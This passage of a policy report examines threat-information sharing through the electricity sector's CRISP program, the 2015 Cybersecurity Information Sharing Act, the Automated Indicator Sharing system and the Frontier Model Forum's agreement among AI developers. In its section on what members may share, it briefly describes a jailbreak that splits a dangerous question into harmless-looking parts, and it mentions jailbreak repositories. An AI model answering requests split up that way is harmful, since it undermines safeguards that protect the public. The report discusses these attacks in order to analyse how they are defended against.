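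Publishing made sense in both cases because the attackers already knew what they had done, the blackouts were public, and utilities that belonged to no center also needed the lessons. But reports that appear twelve weeks or seven months later can help utilities redesign their defenses, not stop an attack in progress. The reports were also incomplete. In 2018, Slowik still listed how the second group had entered the control network as an open question, and defenders would particularly want to know that. To catch intruders in the quiet months before a blackout, someone has to be monitoring the networks.

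### CRISP, from sensor to warning

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) does this monitoring. The US Department of Energy developed it with electric utilities and handed its management to the private sector in 2014. The E-ISAC now manages it under an agreement with the department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL).

A participating utility first gets an "information sharing device", a sensor at the border of its network. PNNL installs the equipment, according to NERC's *E-ISAC Expands Key Cybersecurity Program*. The device collects data on the utility's network traffic and shares it in near real time. The utility still owns the data.

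The data then go to an analysis center that PNNL runs, according to the Municipal Information Network. Analysts there can compare data across utilities, which no single utility can do. Connections to the same obscure server from ten utilities in one week are probably significant, even though a single connection may not be. The analysts also use classified tools and intelligence, so they can recognize an attacker whom the government knows about but has never publicly named.

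Finally, the analysts warn participants about matches through alerts and, when necessary, briefings about their own sites. The program shares both classified and unclassified information with them. E-ISAC analysts search the collected data for further threats, and the center posts indicators from the program on its portal, where members without a sensor can use them.

Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an informant that a foreign military unit controls a certain server. If the agency published the server's address, the unit might work out who the informant was. Under CRISP, an analyst with a security clearance can instead search the utilities' traffic for the address and tell a utility which computer to inspect, without revealing the informant's role.

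This method requires utilities to accept a warning without seeing all the evidence, which is easier if earlier warnings proved right. If every utility suddenly blocks the same server, the attacker may guess that someone has identified it. The analysts can delay or narrow a warning to avoid this, but then some utilities stay exposed for longer.

The best evidence that CRISP works is its early reporting on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that sought lasting access to US infrastructure for possible later disruption. According to Ball, CRISP began reporting on the group to its participants and the Department of Energy in October 2022, seven months before CISA and Microsoft did so publicly. Volt Typhoon relied heavily on tools already on its victims' machines and on hijacked home and small-office routers. File hashes are of little use against such an attacker, so it helps to have analysts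 who can compare traffic across many companies.

Ball gave this account while asking Congress to fund the program, and he did not say how many utilities found or removed the group because of the early reports. His dates show that CRISP detected something before the public knew about it, but not how much damage this prevented.

CRISP monitors a utility's information technology, such as email and office systems, rather than its more dangerous operational technology, which includes the equipment that opens circuit breakers. Intruders often reach operational technology through information technology, so the network border is a sensible place for a sensor, but a sensor there may miss an intruder who uses a maintenance contractor's direct connection. In 2020 NERC announced two pilot projects to extend CRISP to operational technology.

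AI developers could use a similar arrangement against the theft of model weights, because a large transfer of files to a suspicious server looks much the same at a developer as at a utility. It would be harder to use against adversarial distillation, because the signs are in customers' accounts and queries, which many customers would not want a government laboratory to receive.

### Who takes part, and what it costs

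The published figures for CRISP's reach differ in date and in what they count.

| Source | Date | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Undated, after 2014 | More than 26 utilities, with 75% of US electricity customers |
| PNNL | Online in May 2024 | Participants that deliver over 80% of US electricity |
| Ball | December 2025 | Participants with over 90% of US customers |

The Department of Energy's count shows how concentrated the industry is, with a few dozen large companies serving most households. PNNL's share measures electricity delivered, not customers, so the rise from 75% to 90% is only a rough sign of growth. The remaining 10% of customers are spread across many small municipal and cooperative utilities.

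Cost is one reason these utilities don't join CRISP. Participants pay a fee, though the E-ISAC's guide doesn't give the amount, and they need staff who can respond to what CRISP finds. Since 2018, the Department of Energy has supported smaller utilities through a program called CRISP +30, which previously received about $3 million a year. If that paid for 30 utilities, as the name suggests, each received about $100,000 a year in support.

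A subsidy is easier to justify for these sensors than for ordinary security equipment. Some small utilities supply remote military sites, so an attacker may try them first. A sensor at such a utility can then give large companies early warning, but without a subsidy the small utility's customers would have to pay for it. Ball said these utilities' contributions were often significant and asked Congress to fund the program sufficiently.

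Utilities have cheaper options than CRISP. Members without it can read its indicators on the portal, and the E-ISAC offers an automated feed in the STIX and TAXII formats. Another service, VISOR, uses public search tools to find a member's outdated or badly configured machines over the internet, so the member need not install anything. In E&E News' *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*, a Homeland Security official stressed that the federal government's Automated Indicator Sharing program also offered small companies free indicators. These services all help, but none monitors network traffic for small utilities that have no staff to do it.

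Some utilities have also been uneasy about CRISP because it is, according to E&E News, one of the few government-linked programs that actively scan private US networks. Manny Cancel, then head of the E-ISAC, responded by pointing to the large utilities that take part. Their participation suggests that companies with good lawyers find the terms acceptable, though a small utility might lack the means to check them itself.

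The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave utilities legal protection when they shared information with the government. When the Act lapsed in the autumn of 2025, NERC's *Statement on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* described the E-ISAC's sharing as "business as usual" because the E-ISAC is a private entity. NERC still called the Act's protections important.

### GridEx

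Every two years the E-ISAC runs GridEx, an exercise in which utilities respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks. The exercise lets companies discuss weaknesses without disclosing a real incident. In "distributed play", organizations work through the scenario at their own sites, while executives and officials discuss the larger decisions in a separate tabletop session.

More than 370 organizations joined the GridEx VIII exercise in November 2025, up from over 250 in 2023, according to SecurityWeek (2025). Part of the increase came from new and easier ways to participate. The total equals only about a fifth of the E-ISAC's members and partners. Organizations that volunteer are probably better prepared than those that don't, so the results may overstate how prepared the industry is.

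NERC released its report on the exercise on March 2, 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026). In one scenario, several drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. Participants found that government agencies gave differing guidance on which laws apply to drone detection and which technology a utility may legally use. A NERC vice president told Utility Dive that utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". US aviation rules treat a drone like any other aircraft, and utilities fear the penalties for interfering with one in flight.

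NERC recommended that the US and Canadian governments work with industry to identify technology that utilities can legally use against drones and clarify what help is available. A sharing center cannot solve this problem, because a utility that receives a perfect warning about a drone still may not be allowed to stop it. The exercise was useful because it revealed this problem before a real incident. Earlier rounds had exposed weaknesses in emergency communications, and the E-ISAC and its partners then reviewed the tools that industry leaders would use to coordinate in a crisis.

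### Slow declassification

Critics often complain that government warnings arrive late because officials must first decide what they can declassify. Declassification may account for part of the seven months between CRISP's first reports on Volt Typhoon and the public announcement. CISA and Microsoft also needed some of that time to investigate, and the dates do not show how much went to declassification.

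CRISP partly answers the complaint, because a utility can act on an address or an instruction to check a machine while the intelligence behind it stays secret. The Department of Energy's newer Energy Threat Analysis Center goes further by bringing company experts and officials together in classified and unclassified meetings. Companies can explain which details they need, so officials can concentrate on releasing those. In December 2025 the center was still a pilot, and Ball asked Congress to authorize it.

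Small utilities gain the least from the classified meetings because few have employees with clearances or the time to attend. They depend on the unclassified version of a warning, so they learn of the attack later if declassification is delayed.

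## US government sharing programs and the 2015 Act

A bank that sends an attacker's server address to FS-ISAC, or a utility that sends one to the E-ISAC, may also hand over information about its own customers and staff. Company lawyers used to worry that privacy and wiretapping laws forbade this, or that someone who appeared in the data would sue. Congress passed the 2015 Act to remove those worries. The Act allows but does not require companies to share threat indicators with one another and with the government, and it protects them from lawsuits if they follow its rules.

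The Act, often abbreviated as CISA 2015, also told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to build a system for receiving indicators from companies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives the Act much credit for this. Its *Implementation of CISA 2015* says companies previously had no readily available way to share threat information. That is an overstatement, since FS-ISAC and the E-ISAC were both 16 years old by then, but few companies in sectors without such centers had anything comparable.

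### What the Act covers

The Act protects only the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", so a great deal depends on how it defines them. A cyber threat indicator is information that is necessary to describe or identify any of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as unusual traffic that seems to probe a system for weaknesses
- a way to defeat a security control or exploit a vulnerability
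- a vulnerability itself
- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- an attacker's remote control of machines
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen data
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure

The last item makes the list very broad, but it depends on another defined term, "cybersecurity threat." The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), from the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies (IC OIG), summarizes the term as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the system's security, availability, confidentiality or integrity. The definition excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and actions that "solely" violate a consumer term of service or a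 consumer license. The second exclusion matters a lot for AI developers.

A defensive measure is anything that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability when applied to a system. Examples include a firewall rule and a program that recognizes malicious files. The definition excludes measures that destroy or break into other people's machines without their consent. A company may therefore share a method for blocking an attacker's server, but the Act doesn't protect it for sharing a method for destroying that server.

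The Act currently takes these definitions from section 650 of title 6 of the U.S. Code. Congress could widen what companies may share by amending that section alone.

### Conditions and protections

Before a company shares an indicator, it must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. It can do this manually or with software. The duty covers only information that the company knows, when it shares the indicator, to be personal information about a specific individual. For a malicious email, the company would keep the forged sender and the attacker's link but delete the names of the employees who received it.

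If the company meets these conditions, a court must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over the sharing. Recipients get the same protection. The protection does not extend to the break-in itself, so customers can still sue a company for poor security after an intruder takes their data. The Act also creates no duty to share an indicator or act on one, so a bank that ignores a rival's warning is not liable under the Act for doing so.

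A company that shares information with the government generally gets the liability protection only if it uses the process that DHS runs. There are exceptions for follow-up communications about an indicator it has already shared and for communications between a regulated company and its regulator. A security chief can lawfully email an indicator straight to a contact at the FBI, but the company then loses this protection. The requirement to use the DHS process doesn't apply to sharing with a private ISAC.

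Indicators shared with the government under the Act are exempt from federal and state public-records laws, so a journalist or a competitor can't obtain them by request. A company doesn't give up trade-secret protection or legal privilege by sending them. The Act also exempts sharing between companies from antitrust law.

Federal, state and local authorities may not use the indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions, but regulators may use them to inform new rules for information systems. Similarly, NERC allows members' reports to the E-ISAC to influence standards, but the reports are not supposed to reach enforcement staff. Because the Act says "lawful", it is unclear whether the protection covers an indicator that reveals a violation, such as a missing patch required by a rule. A cautious lawyer might therefore give the same advice that some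 electricity companies have received.

The government may also use indicators to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. An AI developer that reports an attempt to steal its model weights would probably welcome that use.

### Four AI cases

Congress wrote the definitions with ordinary computer intrusions in mind. They fit some threats to AI developers well and others badly. The four cases below apply the definitions as written, but a court might read them differently.

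Suppose an intruder uses an engineer's stolen password to enter the storage system that holds a developer's model weights. The Act plainly covers this, because the intruder has tried without authorization to breach the confidentiality of information on a system. The developer can share the intruder's network address, his tools, how he got around the login check and a description of what he copied. The developer should remove the engineer's name unless rivals need it to find the same intruder, which they might if the engineer works for a contractor that serves several developers.

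It is doubtful whether the Act covers a jailbreak prompt. A company would argue that the prompt is a method of defeating a security control. But the Act defines security controls as those that protect an information system, or the information on it, from unauthorized effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. A safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to make a poison protects people outside the system. The company can reasonably reply that a model that disregards its instructions has lost its integrity, but this argument is untested. If the prompt makes an AI agent reveal another customer's files or run commands it has no permission to run, the prompt attacks the system itself, and the Act covers it as clearly as it covers the stolen password.

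The Act's coverage of a cluster of accounts used for adversarial distillation is also doubtful. The customers may have paid for every answer, and the developer's complaint is that they used the answers to train a competing model. If they broke only a consumer term of service, the exclusion applies and the Act does not cover the accounts. Many large customers sign commercial contracts instead, so the exclusion may not apply to them, but the developer must still show an unauthorized effort against its system. The developer has a much stronger case if the customers used stolen payment cards, hijacked other people's accounts or evaded a block on their country, because each of those gets around an access control. Even then, it would have to remove customer data not directly related to the threat before sharing the rest.

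Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the Act's existing definitions cover much of what AI needs. He also thought the Act would "absolutely" benefit from definitions for things like distillation attacks. A company deciding whether to send customer records to a rival will want more certainty that the Act covers it.

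The fourth case is an evaluation showing that a model has a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The Act doesn't cover this finding, because it describes what a product can do and nobody has acted against an information system. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a web browser during a test, the developer can share that flaw as a vulnerability, but the Act doesn't protect sharing the finding that the model is good at discovering flaws.

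Developers may still share information that falls outside the Act, but they have to rely on contracts, careful removal of personal data and their lawyers' reading of other laws. The doubtful cases are the ones most specific to AI, where developers have the least experience.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

DHS built the Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) system, which CISA has run since 2016. It is free and carries only unclassified information. According to CISA (2023), AIS receives indicators, removes personal information that isn't directly related to a threat, and sends the indicators out.

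A participant signs the terms of use and connects to CISA's server with software that handles the STIX and TAXII formats. The participant can build or buy this software, according to CISA's *How Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Works*. All submissions now enter at a single point. The system checks whether a record follows the format, and the sender can see whether it passed or is waiting for a human reviewer, according to CISA's answers to common questions. An automated filter looks for personal information, and staff examine anything it catches.

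Senders use a consent label to control who learns their identity. The default label hides it, except as the terms of use allow. Other labels reveal it to federal agencies only or to every participant, according to *Automated Indicator Sharing with CTIX*, a manual from the software vendor Cyware. CISA also attaches an opinion score to indicators that others submit, so that recipients can filter out those CISA considers unreliable.

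CISA then places the record in one or more of three collections: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for companies and other non-federal bodies that have signed a further agreement with CISA. CISA calls the whole process real-time sharing, which is a fair description for a clean record but less so for one that has to wait for human review.

### Participants and indicators

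The DHS inspector general (DHS OIG) reviews the system every two years. The annual counts come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The indicator counts begin in 2017 and include defensive measures.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
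| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

AIS therefore had nearly the same number of participants in 2024 as in its first year. Some of them are ISACs, which can pass indicators on to their own members, so AIS reaches more than 105 organizations.

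Most of the tenfold jump in indicators in 2024 came from a single cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the public collection (about 4.41 million records) and 83% of the federal one (about 4.42 million). Because these counts are nearly equal, the platform almost certainly sent the same indicators to both collections, which means the annual total counts them twice. Without the platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million, a much smaller recovery from 1.05 million the year before.

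The earlier collapse also happened mainly because one participant, a federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators, stopped sharing in 2022. The federal collection shrank by 99%. The Record reported that the agency left because of unspecified security concerns. FS-ISAC has never published how much of its material comes from its most active members. The figure for AIS is public, and it shows that a single participant can greatly increase or reduce the amount of material in the system.

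In 2024, DHS OIG blamed the loss of participants mainly on weak outreach. CISA had no strategy to recruit or keep organizations that produce indicators. Weak outreach explains why few new organizations joined, but it is less convincing as a reason why the number of participants halved between 2020 and 2021, since organizations that were already connected knew about AIS.

The quality of the information may explain more of it. DHS OIG (2022) had found that CISA made limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, even as participation grew. CISA officials told the inspector general's staff that the volume bothered recipients less than the difficulty of picking out what was relevant to their sector. Some recipients preferred smaller, more tailored feeds because their security devices could hold only a limited number of indicators. Commercial products also supported the latest STIX and TAXII versions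 unevenly, so an organization might receive an indicator that its tools could not use.

Some federal agencies were willing to share threat indicators only with other agencies, while others did not want to spend staff time preparing theirs for outsiders. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC OIG) reported that the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not use Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) to receive indicators in 2023 or 2024.

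DHS OIG asked 135 AIS participants for their views. Only ten responded, all from the private sector, and they called AIS useful and effective. This is weak evidence, because participants who value a service are more likely to respond. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. Nobody has published a count of the attacks it stopped, so it is hard to judge whether AIS is worth the cost.

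CISA has given up on sharing classified indicators. It shared 2,315 with a small number of infrastructure companies in 2023 and none in 2024, having concluded that the indicators' successes did not justify the cost of the technology and labor. The Department of Energy reached a different view with CRISP, but CRISP gives a utility an analyst's conclusion about its own network, which is worth more than a classified indicator that few of its staff may see.

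The number of active CISA security clearances for people in the private sector rose from 1,819 in 2023 to 1,991 in 2024. The clearances may help with briefings, but in 2024 CISA shared no classified indicators with the people who held them.

### How much a feed adds

Two academic studies measured how much one collection of indicators adds to another, which AIS has not done. Both examined threat feeds, the streams of addresses and file hashes that companies buy or download, rather than AIS itself.

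In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 feeds of network addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, some free and some commercial. They measured each feed's size, how much of it appeared in no other feed, how early it listed addresses that other feeds also listed, and how many mistakes it contained. Most feeds overlapped very little, even when they claimed to cover the same kind of attack, and larger feeds were not reliably faster or more accurate. The team also checked the feeds against traffic sent to a large block of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact such addresses, so most of this traffic comes from machines scanning for victims. The feeds listed only a small part of these scanners.

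In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues then asked whether expensive intelligence was better. They compared the indicators of two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four large open feeds, and again found almost no overlap. Even for the 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. When both vendors listed an indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average.

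Low overlap is worrying because it can mean that vendors' lists miss most of a group's servers. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 of a group's servers, with 30 on both lists. The first vendor's list contains 3% of the servers the second found. If the vendors searched independently, it probably also contains about 3% of all the group's servers. The group would then have about 33,000 servers, and a customer who bought both lists would still miss 94% of them. The vendors may not search independently, though. If one watches banks in Europe and the other watches governments in Asia, their lists would overlap less than chance predicts, and the true number of servers would be lower.

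Low overlap can be an argument for sharing, because each participant has indicators that the others lack. It also means that a participant can't check most indicators against a second source. The month's delay is a drawback, because an address that arrives so late is mainly useful for searching old logs.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. These customers worried less about coverage than the researchers had expected. Their scarcest resource was their analysts' time, and they valued relevant reports with enough context to act on. AIS recipients wanted much the same thing when they asked for better sorting. A sharing body for AI developers would gain little from copying a system that shares millions of indicators. It would have few members and might handle a few dozen warnings a month, so an analyst could explain each one.

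### An Act on short extensions

The Act had a ten-year term and lapsed on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. The funding law that ended the shutdown in November restored it until January 30, 2026, and further short extensions followed. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the latest bill extended the Act to December 11, 2026. Even after it expires, the Act still applies to actions companies took and information they obtained while it was in force.

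In the days before the first lapse, industry groups and security professionals warned about the loss of legal protection, CyberScoop reported. The effects seem to have been milder than they feared. NERC described the E-ISAC's work as business as usual, and a year later Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more.

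Lawyers at an AI developer that is still deciding whether to tell rivals about an attack may well hesitate to build a program on a statute that could lapse within weeks. Unlike lawyers at banks, which have shared threat indicators for two decades, they are not used to sharing them.

Most legislators who have taken a position want a long renewal. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would extend the Act through fiscal 2035. One would have made the protections retroactive to cover the lapse. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a renewal through 2035 with some changes, but the bill has not reached the House floor.

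Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, has blocked a long-term extension. He told Roll Call that he would support one if Congress adopted his amendment, which would forbid the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Paul objects to CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence what platforms let people post about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters has accused him of confusing the Act with the agency, since both are abbreviated CISA. The Act lets companies share technical signs of attacks and excludes constitutionally protected speech from its definition of a threat. Paul's amendment would therefore address a real dispute about how officials talk to platforms, but not anything the Act authorizes.

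Supporters have therefore turned to the defense authorization bill. Section 1706 of the fiscal 2027 version that the House passed would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk. It would also define AI and critical infrastructure in the Act, update the government's sharing procedures, and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. The government would have to keep the ability to share indicators in real time and to offer voluntary technical help to those who use them.

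On November 1, 2026, 35 business associations urged the leaders of the two Armed Services committees to keep the section in the final bill. The signatories included the US Chamber of Commerce and groups that represent banks, power companies and water utilities. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, so defenders need legal certainty to keep up. The argument is sound for attackers who use AI, but a definition of AI would not settle the jailbreak and distillation cases unless Congress also changed what counts as a security control or a cybersecurity threat.

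A Senate vote on July 14 to begin debate on the defense bill failed, 50 to 46, after Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall funding. The Senate had still not begun debate when the associations wrote, less than six weeks before the Act was due to expire. Daniel preferred a medium-term renewal of the current text, which would give Congress time to add the kinds of information that AI companies will need to share. Renewing the Act until 2035 with only light changes could leave those gaps in place for years, since Congress would have no deadline to return to it.

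DHS OIG also found that CISA had no approved plan for AIS if the Act expired. CISA replied that it did not intend to shut the system down in the near term, and promised to finish evaluating costs and benefits by June 30, 2026. CISA officials expected companies to send fewer indicators without the Act's protection.

### Cuts to the surrounding programs

While Congress argued about the Act, the executive branch cut funding for other sharing programs. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) warns US state and local governments, including small towns and school districts, about attacks. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs it, and federal money once kept membership free. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million from the nonprofit's funding, including its support for a related center for election offices. CISA then let its remaining agreement with the nonprofit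 end on September 30, 2025, the day the Act lapsed. CISA said it would help state and local governments directly through grants and free services, and the nonprofit began charging for membership.

The switch to dues hurts the members most like FS-ISAC's smallest credit unions. A large state can pay dues and employs people who will act on a warning. A town with one computer technician may go without membership, and the center then no longer sees attacks on that town. Dues make a center less dependent on a single government decision, but they tend to exclude the members with the weakest defenses.

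DHS also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. Federal law normally requires public notice, open meetings and published records when officials take advice from an outside group. CIPAC was exempt, so companies and officials had used it since 2006 to privately discuss weaknesses. DHS's replacement is called ANCHOR-CI.

The 2015 Act doesn't fill this gap. It protects indicators that companies send to the government, but a planning session about the failure of a major cloud provider may contain none. Companies can still talk to officials without such a framework, though their lawyers have to consider whether the public may later be entitled to the minutes. AI developers would face the same question if they discussed dangerous capabilities with several agencies at once, because the Act mostly doesn't cover those discussions either.

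Daniel also said that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year, which he attributed to smaller budgets and staff. Legal protection for companies that send information to the government is less useful if the agency has fewer people to analyze it and report back.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union encourage the same kind of sharing with less legal protection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a free platform, launched in 2013, where companies and officials exchange threat information in confidence. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires member states to let companies share such information voluntarily, and a separate regulation, DORA, lets financial firms do the same. Both require firms to tell their authorities when they join a sharing arrangement, and DORA expressly requires the arrangements to respect data protection and competition rules.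 Under NIS2, a company must not face extra obligations because it voluntarily reported an incident. But neither EU law requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing, as the 2015 Act does. An AI developer with European customers must therefore satisfy European privacy law before it sends their account data to a rival, even if the Act would protect it from a lawsuit in the United States.

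## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

In March 2025, the six large US AI developers that make up the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a private information-sharing agreement. Like the 2015 Act, it covers information about an intruder who uses an engineer's stolen password. It also covers a test result showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, which the Act does not.

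Sharing under the agreement is voluntary, so a member that finds a flaw may keep it to itself. The agreement governs which information members may exchange and what a recipient may do with it. The Forum spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025). The lawyers had to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell one another.

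The Forum also practiced sharing information using material that members were publishing anyway, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic and OpenAI's reports on people who misused its models. The Forum tried out briefings on the main lessons and helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other companies. This practice puts few secrets at risk, and each company learns whom to contact at the others.

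### Who belongs

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. As of September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed no announcement of a seventh member. Like FS-ISAC, the Forum is a 501(c)(6) nonprofit. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its members fund it through fees, their representatives sit on its board, and it does not lobby.

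For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company that applied in November 2026 would have to beat only the models already in wide use by November 2025, so a developer several months behind the leaders could still qualify.

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed other, stricter conditions. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and publish guidelines for managing those risks. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and that it supports outside evaluations. It must also commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. An AI developer therefore has to satisfy an organization that its competitors oversee, whereas FS-ISAC does not require a regulated bank to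 prove that its security is good.

### What members may share

The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. If a researcher finds that her company's model refuses a dangerous question but answers it when she splits it into harmless-looking parts, her company can send the method to the other five members, which can try it on their own models. The Forum lists jailbreaks in this category, so members need not argue about whether a jailbreak defeats a "security control", as they would under the 2015 Act. But the agreement is a contract that binds only the six companies, so it cannot stop an outsider from suing one of them over the sharing.

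The second category, threats, covers attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. This category is closest to what banks and utilities exchange. If an intruder tries to copy one member's model weights, that member can send the others the address of the intruder's server and a description of how the intruder got in.

The third category is capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are offensive hacking, model autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer might discover that its unreleased model can guide a novice through a step in growing a pathogen, when earlier models always got that step wrong. Its rivals are probably training similar models, and a warning would let them test those models on that step before release.

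FS-ISAC and the E-ISAC have no real counterpart to this category, since a bank has little reason to warn other banks about what its own products can do. This category is also the most sensitive of the three for the sender, because a report on an unreleased model reveals the sender's progress to competitors.

Members may use the channel only for risks that are specific to frontier AI and serious enough to affect national security or public safety. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this narrow scope brings together the teams that build safeguards and gives them information they can act on. Experience with Automated Indicator Sharing supports this argument, since its recipients had trouble finding the few relevant indicators among millions. But the scope is less clear in practice. OpenAI has confirmed that members also share information about adversarial distillation, which a customer may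 carry out through a paid account, and whether this counts as unauthorized access is debatable.

### Nine permitted uses

A recipient may use shared information only for purposes on a fixed list, which the Forum published in May 2026.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of attacks and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Change how it trains models for safety, for example by generating training data that closes a known gap |
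| Incident response | Prepare procedures for a specific threat in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design tests that find safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defenses against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Advance research on AI safety and enable independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Improve systems that notice odd behavior, unauthorized access or misuse |
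| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

The Traffic Light Protocol limits who recipients may share information with, but leaves them largely free to use it as they choose. This is rarely a problem among banks, because they can do little with the address of a thief's server except block it. Information about an AI model has many more commercial uses.

Suppose one developer sends 500 prompts that get its model to give advice on cyberattacks, along with the model's answers, to another developer. The list allows the recipient to train a filter on the prompts and test its own model with them. It rules out showing the prompts to customers who are choosing between the two products, training the recipient's model on the answers to make it better at hacking, and using the prompts against the sender's model. The limit to a company's "own systems" in the last row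 is especially important because a jailbreak is a working attack on somebody's product.

The Forum restricts six of the nine permitted uses with words such as "solely" or "only", but the entry for safety research has no such restriction. Research on how a model plans a cyberattack may help a company both prevent attacks and build a more capable model.

A breach would be hard to prove, since the sender can't inspect a rival's training data. A researcher who learns that a competitor's next model is good at finding software flaws also can't forget it when planning his own. The list probably works best against open misuse, such as quoting a rival's weaknesses in a sales pitch. To discourage hidden misuse, members rely on the chance that a company that abuses shared information will receive less of it in the future.

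The published list does not include telling a government either. A member that learns about a dangerous capability from a rival may test and protect its own models, but the list does not clearly permit it to warn officials. A legal duty to report would presumably override the contract.

### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols. A jailbreak repository is a collection of working jailbreaks. It is more useful than a single example because a company can train a filter on part of the collection and use the rest to test whether the filter also stops attacks it has not seen.

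The most concrete result is a set of resources on "dual-use prompts", which are questions that can serve a good or a bad purpose. A question about how a virus spreads between animals, for example, may come from a veterinary student or from someone planning an attack. The Forum used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer such questions about biology and computer security, along with data for testing the models. Joint work on this is sensible because an attacker can take a question to the most permissive model if the six companies set different limits.

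In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them. It also has not published the agreement's text, the number of items shared, how quickly recipients acted on them, or an outside check of any of this. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members exchange warnings every week or a few times a year.

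A single platform supplied most of the indicators in the government's system in 2024, and the Forum's channel could depend just as heavily on one or two members. There is little independent confirmation of the members' sharing. When Bloomberg asked about the exchange of information on distillation, OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* (2026).

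### Compared with an ISAC

The Forum does some of the work of an ISAC but lacks several of its parts.

| | FS-ISAC and E-ISAC | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Thousands of firms in finance; more than 1,900 members and partners in electricity | Six companies |
| Analysts | Staff check reports, compare them and add context | The Forum runs the legal and technical infrastructure and has described no team of threat analysts |
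| Urgent alerts | The E-ISAC's watch desk is open at all hours | The Forum has announced no such desk |
| Government | Both centers pass on information under set conditions, and the E-ISAC manages CRISP with a government laboratory | The Forum is still exploring how to share with government |
| Small firms | Cheaper tiers in finance, a subsidized sensor program in electricity | No direct service |

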